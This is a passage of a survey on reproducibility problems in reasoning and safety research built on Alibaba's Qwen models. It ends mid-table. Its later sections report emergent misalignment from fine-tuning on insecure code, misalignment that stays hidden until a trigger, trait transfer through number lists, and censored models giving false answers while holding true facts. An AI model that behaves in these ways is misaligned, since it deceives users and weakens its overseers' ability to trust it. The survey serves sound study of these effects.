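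Wang and colleagues also gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama the extra mid-training, and its MATH-500 score rose from 20.8% to as much as 42.6%. They did not then train it with reinforcement learning, so they have not shown that the recipe closes the gap at the size most other studies use. Wu and colleagues' audit and Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiment tested no models of the same size, so they do not show whether a 7-billion-parameter Llama with better habits would start to benefit from random rewards.

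### What Alibaba has disclosed

Searching Qwen's training data would answer some of these questions, but Alibaba has published only general descriptions of it, such as those in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*. Wu and colleagues put the largest training total in the Qwen family, counting Qwen3, at 36 trillion tokens. Such totals do not show whether a particular test question was in the data or how often it appeared.

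Alibaba removed some problems that were too close to test questions, such as the remainder problem, but the audit shows that many copies must have got through. The filter may have covered only part of the data, or missed questions with different formatting. Copies may also have come from synthetic text written by earlier Qwen models. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that the training data of early Qwen models may have included parts of common benchmarks. If those models had memorised test questions, they could have reproduced them in the text that Alibaba used to train their successors. This is speculation, and only Alibaba has the records to check it.

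Outsiders also cannot tell where Qwen's habits came from. Gandhi and colleagues found that backtracking and verification are rare even in collections of mathematical web pages such as OpenWebMath, so ordinary web text seems unlikely to explain how often Qwen uses them. Synthetic solutions are a plausible source, but nobody outside Alibaba can check how often those solutions contain the behaviours.

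Open training data lets researchers test their methods on models known to have seen particular questions. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) applied a contamination detector to instruct versions of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, both of which their developers say were trained on the MATH training questions. Based on accuracy, the detector gave 99.2% confidence of contamination for OLMo 3 but only 87.9% for OLMo 2. Based on two other measures, it gave at least 99.5% for OLMo 2. One measure can therefore give a less confident result even when the questions were in the training data. Without open training data for Qwen, researchers cannot tell how often the completion test misses a question that Qwen memorised.

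OLMo 2 could also help test whether contamination is enough to make random rewards work. Researchers could take its checkpoint from the end of pretraining, where random rewards add little, and repeat mid-training twice, with the MATH-500 questions and solutions included in one run and removed from the other. They could then train several copies of each model with random rewards and score them on MATH-500 and new problems. If only the contaminated model made large gains, and only on MATH-500, Wu and colleagues' explanation would be much stronger. The evidence about Qwen would still be indirect, because the effect may depend on how often Alibaba's data repeated each question.

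## Re-measured baselines and what others can repeat

A gain from reinforcement learning is a model's score after training minus its score before. If researchers underestimate the starting score, the gain can look large even when training did little. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised this problem in a 2025 blog post about seven widely shared papers, including one on training with a single example, three that reward a model for being confident in its own answers, and *Spurious Rewards*.

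Chandak and colleagues compared each paper's starting scores with figures from Alibaba or from a standardised re-evaluation. Most of the papers' figures were much lower, and in several cases the untrained model's score in the outside figures was higher than the trained model's score in the paper. They argue that better measurement alone could have produced many of these gains. Without changing the model, a team can raise its score by asking for answers in the right format, extracting them more reliably, allowing longer answers, using the recommended settings or putting worked examples in the prompt. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rerun any of the tests, which limits what they can conclude.

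### How a low starting score enlarges a gain

Shao and colleagues started Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% on MATH-500. The re-evaluation that the critics relied on, by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, gave the same weights 64.3%. (Prabhu worked on both the critique and the re-evaluation.) The difference of 14.9 points comes straight off every gain if the scores after training stay as they are:

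| Reward | Score after training (%) | Gain from 49.4% (points) | Gain from 64.3% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Majority vote | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Incorrect | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Format | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

A low starting score also makes the rewards look more alike. Random rewards produce 74% of the true reward's gain when both start from 49.4%, but only 46% when both start from 64.3%. The format reward produces no gain.

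Other Qwen models show similar gaps. Shao and colleagues reported a baseline of 41.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6%, as Zeng and colleagues had. For the smaller Qwen2.5-Math, Shao's group reported 36.2% and Hochlehnert's measured 51.7%.

The size of the correction depends on which score is used for comparison. Alibaba's own score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is 55.4%, only six points above the disputed figure, but it covers the full MATH test and the prompt included worked examples. Chandak and colleagues concede that comparing a trained model without examples to an untrained one with them is not entirely fair, but they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a change of prompt, which requires no training.

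The subtraction also assumes that a better set-up would help only the untrained model. If the prompt lowered the model's score by 15 points both before and after training, the true gain from random rewards would still be 21.4 points. Scoring both models under the same improved conditions would show whether this assumption holds.

Shao and colleagues repeated their training with different prompts. Runs with three of the prompts started at 49.4% to 63.2% accuracy and ended at similar accuracy. Training therefore seems to recover most of the accuracy lost to a poor prompt, which supports the critics' smaller estimates of the gains. If so, the final scores are also more trustworthy than the gains.

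### An irrelevant prompt that raised the score

In a follow-up post in June 2025, the Spurious Rewards team accepted that a model's sensitivity to prompts leads papers to report different baselines, and said their results hold across several prompts. They also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 19.4 points when they put meaningless text before each question.

The text was "Lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that typesetters use to fill a page, and it was about as long as the prompt from *A Sober Look*. It did not mention mathematics or ask for an answer in a box. Shao and colleagues compared it with four other prompts on the untrained model:

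| Prompt | Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) | Answers the grader could read (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's default | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| The words "Math Problem" | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo* | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| *A Sober Look* | 61.6 | 93.1 |
| Placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1 |

The disputed baseline is therefore the model's score with its developer's default prompt. Unreadable answers explain part of the low score, since the grader could not find an answer in about a fifth of the responses. But the "Math Problem" prompt produced fewer readable answers and still scored higher than the default, so formatting cannot fully explain the low score.

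With the placeholder text, the untrained model came within two points of the model that Shao and colleagues had trained for 300 steps on random rewards and tested with the default prompt. The gap is about as large as the error from the choice of test problems. They caution that random prompts do not always help, so the 19.4 points may partly reflect a lucky choice of text, especially since they scored it on the same 500 problems.

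Hochlehnert and colleagues gave the model no system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's question). When a conversation has none, Qwen2.5-Math's template adds Alibaba's default without notice. Two teams can therefore both report using "no system prompt" but run different experiments.

The revised abstract of Shao and colleagues includes a caveat about gains from random rewards, which brings their position close to that of their critics. They still find that random rewards help Qwen more than Llama or OLMo, but the gain is now 6.5 points, about a third of the one that made the paper famous.

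### Random seeds, small tests and software

A language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so its answers change with the random seed. This randomness usually affects MATH-500 scores less than the prompt does, but it can decide the result on smaller tests.

Hochlehnert and colleagues scored nine models 20 times each with different seeds. Scores for the same model varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions worth 3.3 points each, and by up to 13 points on AMC 2023, which has 40 questions worth 2.5 points each. The researchers describe the variation as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but the standard deviations in their main results are no higher than 9, so the larger figures probably refer to the full range of scores.

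The smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If two teams each tested it once, their scores would differ by more than seven points about 30% of the time. Researchers who test a model once before training and once after could report such a difference as progress.

Averaging ten runs makes it easier to separate real gains from chance. Open-RS3, made from the distilled model by reinforcement learning, averaged 29.7%, a gain of one point with a standard error of about two. DeepScaleR, made from the same model, averaged 37.0%, a gain of 8.3 points, which is more than three times the standard error. But the test has only 30 questions, and a different set could still change the ranking, even with repeated runs.

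Settings that papers often leave out also affect scores. Temperature, which controls how readily a model picks unlikely tokens, changed accuracy by up to 15 points. The same model's AIME 2024 score differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters, even when averaged over several seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two models in two scoring programs. One model scored the same in both, and the other scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other, a larger gap than the one or two points they describe as typical.

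Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated published models under one set-up and found that reinforcement learning with correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Three methods raised its score from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%, though Alibaba's own instruct version scored 82.9%. On AIME 2025, the base model scored 8.7% and the three trained versions between 7.8% and 10.7%, and these differences are within the noise. The researchers see this as overfitting to older tests. Memorised questions are another possible cause, given the signs of contamination in those tests.

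Every model in the study's main comparison descends from Qwen, including the distilled DeepSeek models. The study is good evidence about how to measure progress on Qwen, but it cannot show whether the three methods would work on another model family.

False gains can also come from giving the trained model more attempts at each question than the base model, a practice Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticize in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, so the extra attempts alone could account for a large "gain".

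### What open weights let others repeat

Researchers could find these problems because they had the models. A company that sells access to a closed model can change or withdraw it, and then nobody outside can repeat an experiment on the old version. According to Dunivin, researchers can archive downloadable weights, test them independently, run them on their own computers or through another provider, and adapt them. A 7-billion-parameter model is small enough for a university to keep an exact copy indefinitely.

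Independent checks of trained models show the benefit. Tu and colleagues averaged 32 single attempts at each question, and Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs. Here are their results on AIME 2024 for three models, all trained from the same distilled version of Qwen:

| Model | Published score (%) | Hochlehnert and colleagues (%) | Tu and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
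| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |

The two re-measurements are within about three points of each other for all three models, and for Open-RS3 they are much closer to each other than to the published score. Published scores are not always too high, however. Tu and colleagues report 14 comparisons, and in six of them the published score was lower than their own. They take the differences as evidence that scores are sensitive to the set-up, since some papers used different scoring rules.

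A shared base model also makes it easier to compare methods. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. All three started from identical parameters, so differences between their final scores must come from the training or from chance. If one team had used Llama and another Qwen, nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the method. This is an advantage of so many groups choosing Qwen, and spreading the same work over many model families would lose some of it.

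### What withheld training data prevents

Open weights let others repeat an experiment, but they don't show why it came out as it did. Developers often withhold the training data, so Dunivin cautions that using open weights is not the same as practising open science.

Contamination checks are the clearest example. Tu and colleagues ran their own version of the completion test and acknowledge that it can miss reworded versions of training questions. They did not search directly for matching text, partly because that requires access to the training data.

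Without the data, researchers also cannot trace a behaviour to its source. Shao and colleagues tried to trace Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of reasoning in code. Asked to convert 999 to base six, the model wrote a Python function, and it wrote similar code for 1,000, 998 and 100. When they asked how to express 999 objects using only the digits 0 to 5, it treated this as the same problem but solved it in words.

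Shao and colleagues suspect that the model uses code when a question resembles training examples that came with code solutions. To test this properly, they would need to find those examples, remove them and retrain the model, which only Alibaba can do.

The same experiment is possible with Olmo. In OLMo 2 7B, the code habit appears only after instruction tuning, so it probably came from the instruction data, which the Allen Institute has published. A researcher could remove the solutions that contain Python, repeat the fine-tuning on the base model and see whether the habit disappears. If it did, she could add the solutions back a few at a time to see how many are needed to produce it. Many university groups could fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model.

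Tracing a behaviour to pretraining would take more work. The larger Olmo 3 model's pretraining data would fill roughly 22 terabytes, assuming about four characters per token, and few groups could afford to repeat that stage. Its mid-training data is smaller, at about 400 gigabytes. Open data also doesn't prevent the problems with scoring, since a bad prompt or a single seed can mislead researchers just as easily with Olmo.

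### Proposed remedies and what they cost

Reporting scores more reliably takes few extra resources. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small tests at least ten times with different seeds and reporting the average and standard deviation. They also advise researchers to publish their prompts, code and outputs, and to tune settings such as temperature separately for each model. However, using the test itself to pick the best temperature inflates the score. Chandak and colleagues ask authors to release their trained models and the answer to each question, so that others can tell whether a wrong score came from the model or the grader.

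Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard:

- The trained model and the base model get the same number of attempts, and the paper reports how accuracy changes as that number grows.
- Each result comes from at least three seeds.
- The paper reports how often each model declines to answer, and whether its confidence matches its accuracy.
- The authors check for contamination and include at least one test that shows no sign of it.

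Ten runs on each of three small tests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023) and three runs on MATH-500 require 2,500 answers. A single training run in *Spurious Rewards* produced about 307,000, so scoring this carefully adds less than 1% to the number of answers. Models that write very long answers need more compute than this count suggests. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their standard makes evaluation take more resources but think it is worthwhile.

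These recommendations mostly concern how many times researchers score a trained model. Repeating the training is a separate and much more expensive check. Random rewards worked only half the time on Mao and colleagues' most responsive OLMo 2 checkpoint. If a method works that often, five training runs have a 97% chance of including at least one success.

Adding a second model family roughly doubles the cost of an experiment. Suppose a team tests a new reward, a correct reward and a random one on both Qwen and Llama, with five training runs for each combination. That makes 30 runs, or about $11,500 at the price of a run in *Spurious Rewards*, which many student projects cannot afford. A cheaper plan is to run each combination once and repeat only the runs that the paper's main claim depends on, though this could miss a method that works only sometimes.

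Testing a model on problems written after its release takes little computing, but the problems don't stay new for long. AIME 2025 was new to Qwen2.5 but about a year old when Alibaba released Qwen3.5. It also has only 30 questions, so for a model that solves 10% of such problems, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 5.5 points. Newly generated arithmetic problems avoid both difficulties but test a narrower skill.

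Some 2026 papers already follow much of this advice. Mao and colleagues used several model families, newly generated problems and up to 32 runs from one checkpoint. But they were studying how unreliable random rewards are, so their paper is weak evidence of how people test an ordinary new method.

Major conferences have also accepted papers about the problem. Shao and colleagues presented theirs at ICML in 2026, and ICLR accepted *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which links conflicting conclusions about reinforcement learning to the match between model and task. Acceptance shows that reviewers take the issue seriously, but it does not oblige other authors to change their methods.

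The broadest evidence comes from Dunivin, who found that the share of papers using only one model family fell from 55.1% in 2023 to 35.7% in the first half of 2026. This is consistent with researchers testing their claims more widely, but the decline also reflects the growing number of good models, and papers that use a second family do not always use it to repeat the test.

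## Safety experiments that use Qwen

Safety researchers need open weights because they often damage a model on purpose, for example by training it to give harmful advice, or they examine its internals while it misbehaves. They usually start from instruct models, since they want to know how a well-behaved model goes wrong. Qwen's early lead in mathematics matters much less for this work. A fault found in Qwen may not appear in other models, or may have different causes there.

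### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and Qwen

In February 2025, Jan Betley and seven co-authors described an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes. The model learned to write insecure code and also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code presented as teaching material.

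Among the models the original team tested, emergent misalignment was most pronounced in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's programming model, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). That made Qwen an obvious choice for researchers who wanted to study the effect in a model whose internals they could examine. The two models were not necessarily equally affected, though, and GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the original team had picked after the fact, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

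Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They fine-tuned each open model once on insecure code and once on secure code, then asked each version to complete 240 neutral sentence openings, three times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. The researchers measured the effect as the gap in scores between the insecure and secure versions, using two random seeds.

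| Model | Parameters (billions) | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4–120 | no effect | no effect |

GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so with both seeds. The difference between these two and the rest is small. Llama 3.1 70B's gap of 0.99 on the first seed was not significant, while Qwen3-235B's gap of 1.02 was.

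Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that larger models are more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect. But every open model they tested above 120 billion parameters was Chinese, so their results for open models cannot separate the effect of size from that of the developer. The only large American model in the comparison is GPT-4o, which they estimate has 200 billion parameters.

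*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code lowered alignment in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two very large Qwen models, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. Smaller Qwen models are less predictable. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder was among the most affected models in the original study, but Schreiber and Goldstein cite another team that found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training it on insecure code. Comparing GPT-4o with "Qwen" therefore makes little sense unless the Qwen model is named.

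Some of the difference between GPT-4o and Qwen may also come from the training method. Researchers fine-tune GPT models through OpenAI's paid service, which does not disclose its procedure in detail. They usually fine-tune Qwen with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights. *Persona-Model Collapse* kept the procedure the same within each model family but could not do so between OpenAI's models and Alibaba's.

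### Model organisms in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Safety researchers borrowed the term "model organism" from biology for a language model that they deliberately train to have a fault. Training on insecure code is a poor way to make one because it has only a weak effect on many open models. In 2025 Turner and colleagues created three better datasets, which contain bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. Training on them produced broad misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, even with the smallest possible LoRA adapter.

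These organisms are cheap to make. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) made them from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo 3 7B, and each took 20 to 75 minutes on one processor. At $2 an hour, that is less than $3, compared with about $400 for one reinforcement-learning run in *Spurious Rewards*. Generating and scoring the answers costs extra, but safety researchers can afford to test a second model family far more easily than researchers who train models to reason.

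*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) has the most controlled comparison. It fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets with the same settings, then tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. It excluded test items from the same subject area as the training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice was not scored on medical questions. For 12 of the datasets, it also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers.

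Models differ in how often they misbehave before any fine-tuning, so Domingues and colleagues measured the increase as a share of the room left for one. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the shift is:

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A model that goes from 20% to 60% has a shift of 0.5. The table gives the average over all behaviours and datasets.

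| Model | Developer | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | Mistral | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Google | 0.220 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Google | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 0.197 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 0.001 |

The effect ranges from moderate to none across the three Qwen models, so model family is a weak predictor of it. Size is also a weak predictor here, although the largest model has 70 billion parameters, well below the 200 billion at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects.

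The result for Qwen3.8-27B may be an artefact of the LoRA settings. In 48 of its 64 layers, the model combines information across a text with a mechanism other than ordinary attention, and the settings left that mechanism untouched. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning therefore had less effect on this model than on the others. If so, a researcher who replaced Qwen3-8B with the newer model and kept the same script could wrongly conclude that Alibaba had solved the problem. Ministral's high score also needs caution, because its general ability fell by 6.7 percentage points and some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination with only one seed.

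Domingues and colleagues put the eight questions from Betley's original experiment to eight models trained on insecure code, and the average misalignment rate rounded to 0.00. On a test that Domingues and colleagues designed, discrimination shifted by an average of 0.18. A researcher who ran only the original experiment would probably have reported a failure to replicate, although the training had changed the models' behaviour.

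The format of the training data can also create an apparent difference between model families. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Models trained on the code versions became less misaligned, by an average of 52.5%. A comparison of Qwen trained on medical advice with Llama trained on insecure code would therefore provide very little evidence about how the two families differ.

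Li and colleagues also tested whether misalignment can be predicted before training. They recorded each model's internal activity on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts, then measured each test prompt's distance from the average training prompt. The closer a test prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families, which makes this one of the better examples of a safety finding that carries over between model families.

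All these rates depend on how researchers score the answers. In *Position*, a critical review of misalignment research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers in several reasonable ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A gap of a few points between Qwen in one paper and Llama in another could come entirely from the scoring.

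### Persona vectors in two families

Runjin Chen and four co-authors introduced persona vectors in 2025. They instructed a model to behave in an evil way, then in a kind way, and recorded its internal activations $h$ each time. The persona vector is the difference between the averages:

$$v = \mathrm{mean}(h_{\text{evil}}) - \mathrm{mean}(h_{\text{kind}})$$

Researchers can then check whether fine-tuning has moved a model along $v$, or add or subtract $v$ to change its behaviour. The team tested the method on a Qwen model and a Llama model and found that narrow fine-tuning shifted the persona in both.

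A vector computed in Qwen is meaningless in Llama because each model arranges its activations differently, so researchers reuse the method but compute a new vector for each model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) addresses the general question of which parts of a claim about one model's internals should hold in another. The claim that both models have a direction for "evil" is about language models in general, but the layer where that direction works best could easily be specific to Qwen.

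*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) examined how safety training interacts with the language of a request in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. It used sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's activity into features a person can interpret. The team had to train 60 of them, one for each layer of the Llama and Qwen models, but could download a full set that Google had published for Gemma. Published tools like Google's make a model family easier to study, and may influence which family researchers choose as much as the model itself does.

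Li and colleagues dispute the idea that emergent misalignment is a change of persona. A fine-tuned model gave more harmful answers to prompts close to the training data than to other prompts, but a model told to be evil did not. They also compared the directions associated with misalignment in models trained on different data. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0), while those from medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Qwen showed the same split between data in an advice or chat format and data in a code format. Because the pattern appears in two model families, it probably isn't peculiar to Qwen.

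### Subliminal learning and the shared base model

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait to another model through data unrelated to that trait. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student often named a cat when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. It occurred when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when their base models were initialised independently.

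Simplified mathematics shows why the starting point could matter. Suppose that teacher and student both begin with parameters $\theta_0$, and that acquiring the trait moves the teacher a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction $d$. The student then learns to copy the teacher's output on some input. Let $J$ describe how the output for that input changes as the parameters change. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about $\varepsilon J d$, so one training step of size $\eta$ on the squared difference moves the student by:

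$$\Delta_S = \eta\,\varepsilon\, J^{\top} J\, d$$

To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply it by $d$:

$$d \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert J d \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result can't be negative for any input, so even lists of numbers move the student towards the teacher or leave it where it is. The argument needs the same $J$ for both models, which is true only if they start from the same parameters. It does not show how far the student moves, or that it acquires the teacher's love of cats.

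Among open models, Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only for a few animal preferences. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on the LoRA add-on's rank, which determines the add-on's size. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, which Cloud and colleagues had used. A preference for eagles transferred weakly at rank 8 and strongly at rank 64. Both effects faded at higher ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues also found subliminal learning in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

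Nief and colleagues' strangest finding concerns Alibaba's default system prompt, which also complicated the Qwen2.5-Math baselines. In Qwen2.5-7B, the prompt includes a sentence identifying the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The researchers kept this sentence in place while training a student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. When asked about animals, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the sentence present and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Most of the effect returned when the researchers applied the add-on only at the word "Qwen". Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in both training and testing strengthened the effect, which peaked at 75.8%.

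A team that left out the default sentence at test time would have concluded that Qwen resists subliminal learning, and a team that used Llama would have concluded that open models in general resist it.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested whether subliminal learning requires a shared base model. The experiments used Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose developers publish enough for others to compare models that differ in only one respect, such as the order of the training data. A student counted as a success if it was more likely than every control student to name the target animal.

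| Teacher and student | Successful students (%) | Median gain among successes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base, but a shared base makes it far stronger. The weak result in the third row is not due to chance, since 5,010 students succeeded and random variation would rarely have produced more than 586. Transfer is also easier when the student is trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, as in a common kind of distillation. With that method, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, which included Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

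Tang and colleagues also produced subliminal learning in a small Pythia model with full fine-tuning, so it can occur without LoRA. Their disagreement with Nief and colleagues may come from the difference in model size, since Pythia-160M has less than one-fortieth as many parameters as Qwen2.5-7B.

How the trait is transferred also seems to vary. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes two earlier explanations. One is that the signal sits in the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. The other is that unrelated tokens are entangled, so making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that appeared equally often, which preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. In earlier studies of GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, shuffling the numbers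 removed most of the effect.

In subliminal learning, the base model helps to produce the effect rather than just being the setting in which researchers study it, so "Qwen2.5-7B teaching Qwen2.5-7B" and "Qwen2.5-7B teaching Llama" are different experiments. The name "Qwen" alone isn't precise enough, since Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B have different weights. The practical risk depends on how many models share a parent. If most new derivatives descend from a few Qwen models, developers who train one derivative on another's output will meet the shared-parent condition for strong transfer more often than they would with a wider mix of parents. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

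### Censored models as a test of hidden knowledge

Some research questions exist because the models are Chinese. Safety researchers want to detect when a model is concealing something it knows, and to extract that information. To test a method for this, they need a model known to hide true information. Until recently they had to make one, usually by training a model to keep a secret, and a planted secret may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary development.

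*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies models that Chinese developers had already trained to suppress knowledge. Qwen3 often gives false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but it occasionally answers correctly, so it must have the knowledge.

They generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using 10 for tuning their methods and 90 for testing. To decide what was true, they collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, which does not censor these topics. They kept the facts that appeared at least three times and had another model check them. This left more than 1,500 facts. They then tried various methods on Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking:

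- In next-token completion, the model continues a plain document, outside its usual conversation format, in which an unbiased AI is about to answer the question.
- In few-shot prompting, the model first sees 16 correct answers to unrelated questions.
- Honesty fine-tuning trains the model on honest answers to questions that have nothing to do with China.

All three methods worked well, though none removed all the false answers. The largest improvement came from honesty fine-tuning of the smaller model. Over ten attempts at each question, the model revealed 26% of the facts before fine-tuning and 73% after. The training data contained nothing about the sensitive topics, so the facts must already have been in the model.

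Honesty may not explain the whole improvement. Showing Qwen3 examples of ordinary conversation, with no emphasis on truth, also helped, and so did fine-tuning on a standard chat dataset. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that such methods may simply weaken the censorship training. If so, they can still help recover the facts, but they may work less well on a model whose dishonesty has a different cause.

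They also asked the models to judge whether their own answers were false. When the answers were presented as another model's work, the censored models judged them almost as accurately as GPT-4.1-mini did.

Next-token completion and few-shot prompting also worked on DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. The three developers are all Chinese and presumably censor for similar reasons, so the results show that the methods work on larger models, but not whether they would work on other kinds of lies. The researchers had considered a version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 70B, but it gave far fewer false answers than the original, perhaps because Llama itself is not censored. Without that censorship, Llama cannot serve as a second model family in this line of work.

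### Qwen as a laboratory tool

Safety researchers also use Qwen to prepare experiments on other models. Li and colleagues chose their 822 test prompts by instructing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be evil and keeping the candidates that drew a harmful answer. Their Gemma and Olmo results therefore rest on prompts selected for their effect on Qwen. Tang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to write the documents that gave some of their Pythia teacher models a favourite animal.

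The clearest conflict is in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which ranks gpt-oss (OpenAI's open models), Qwen3-Next and Gemma as the three safest open model families. It used Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, another Alibaba model, to classify which answers were safe. If Alibaba trained both models to similar standards, the classifier could favour Qwen's style of refusal. The ranking may still be right, and scoring a sample of the answers with another developer's classifier would be a simple check.

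### How often researchers test a second family

The table compares eleven studies from 2025 and 2026.

| Study | Question | Models | Second family tested? | Did the effect hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and co-authors | Does insecure code cause broad misalignment? | GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and others | Yes | Strongest in the two named |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Does it recur across seeds and sizes? | GPT-4o and 12 models from Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss | Yes | In GPT-4o; consistently in 2 of 12 open models |
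| *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* | Does insecure code lower alignment in large models? | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, two Qwen models | Yes | In all four |
| *Conditional misalignment* (2026) | Can misalignment hide until a prompt mentions code? | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Domingues and colleagues | How susceptible are different open models? | Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Ministral | Yes | Clearly in most; almost absent in one Qwen model |
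| Li and colleagues | Can misalignment be predicted before training? | Qwen, Gemma, Olmo | Yes | In all 12 combinations |
| Runjin Chen and co-authors | Can a vector track a change of persona? | Qwen, Llama | Yes | Yes |
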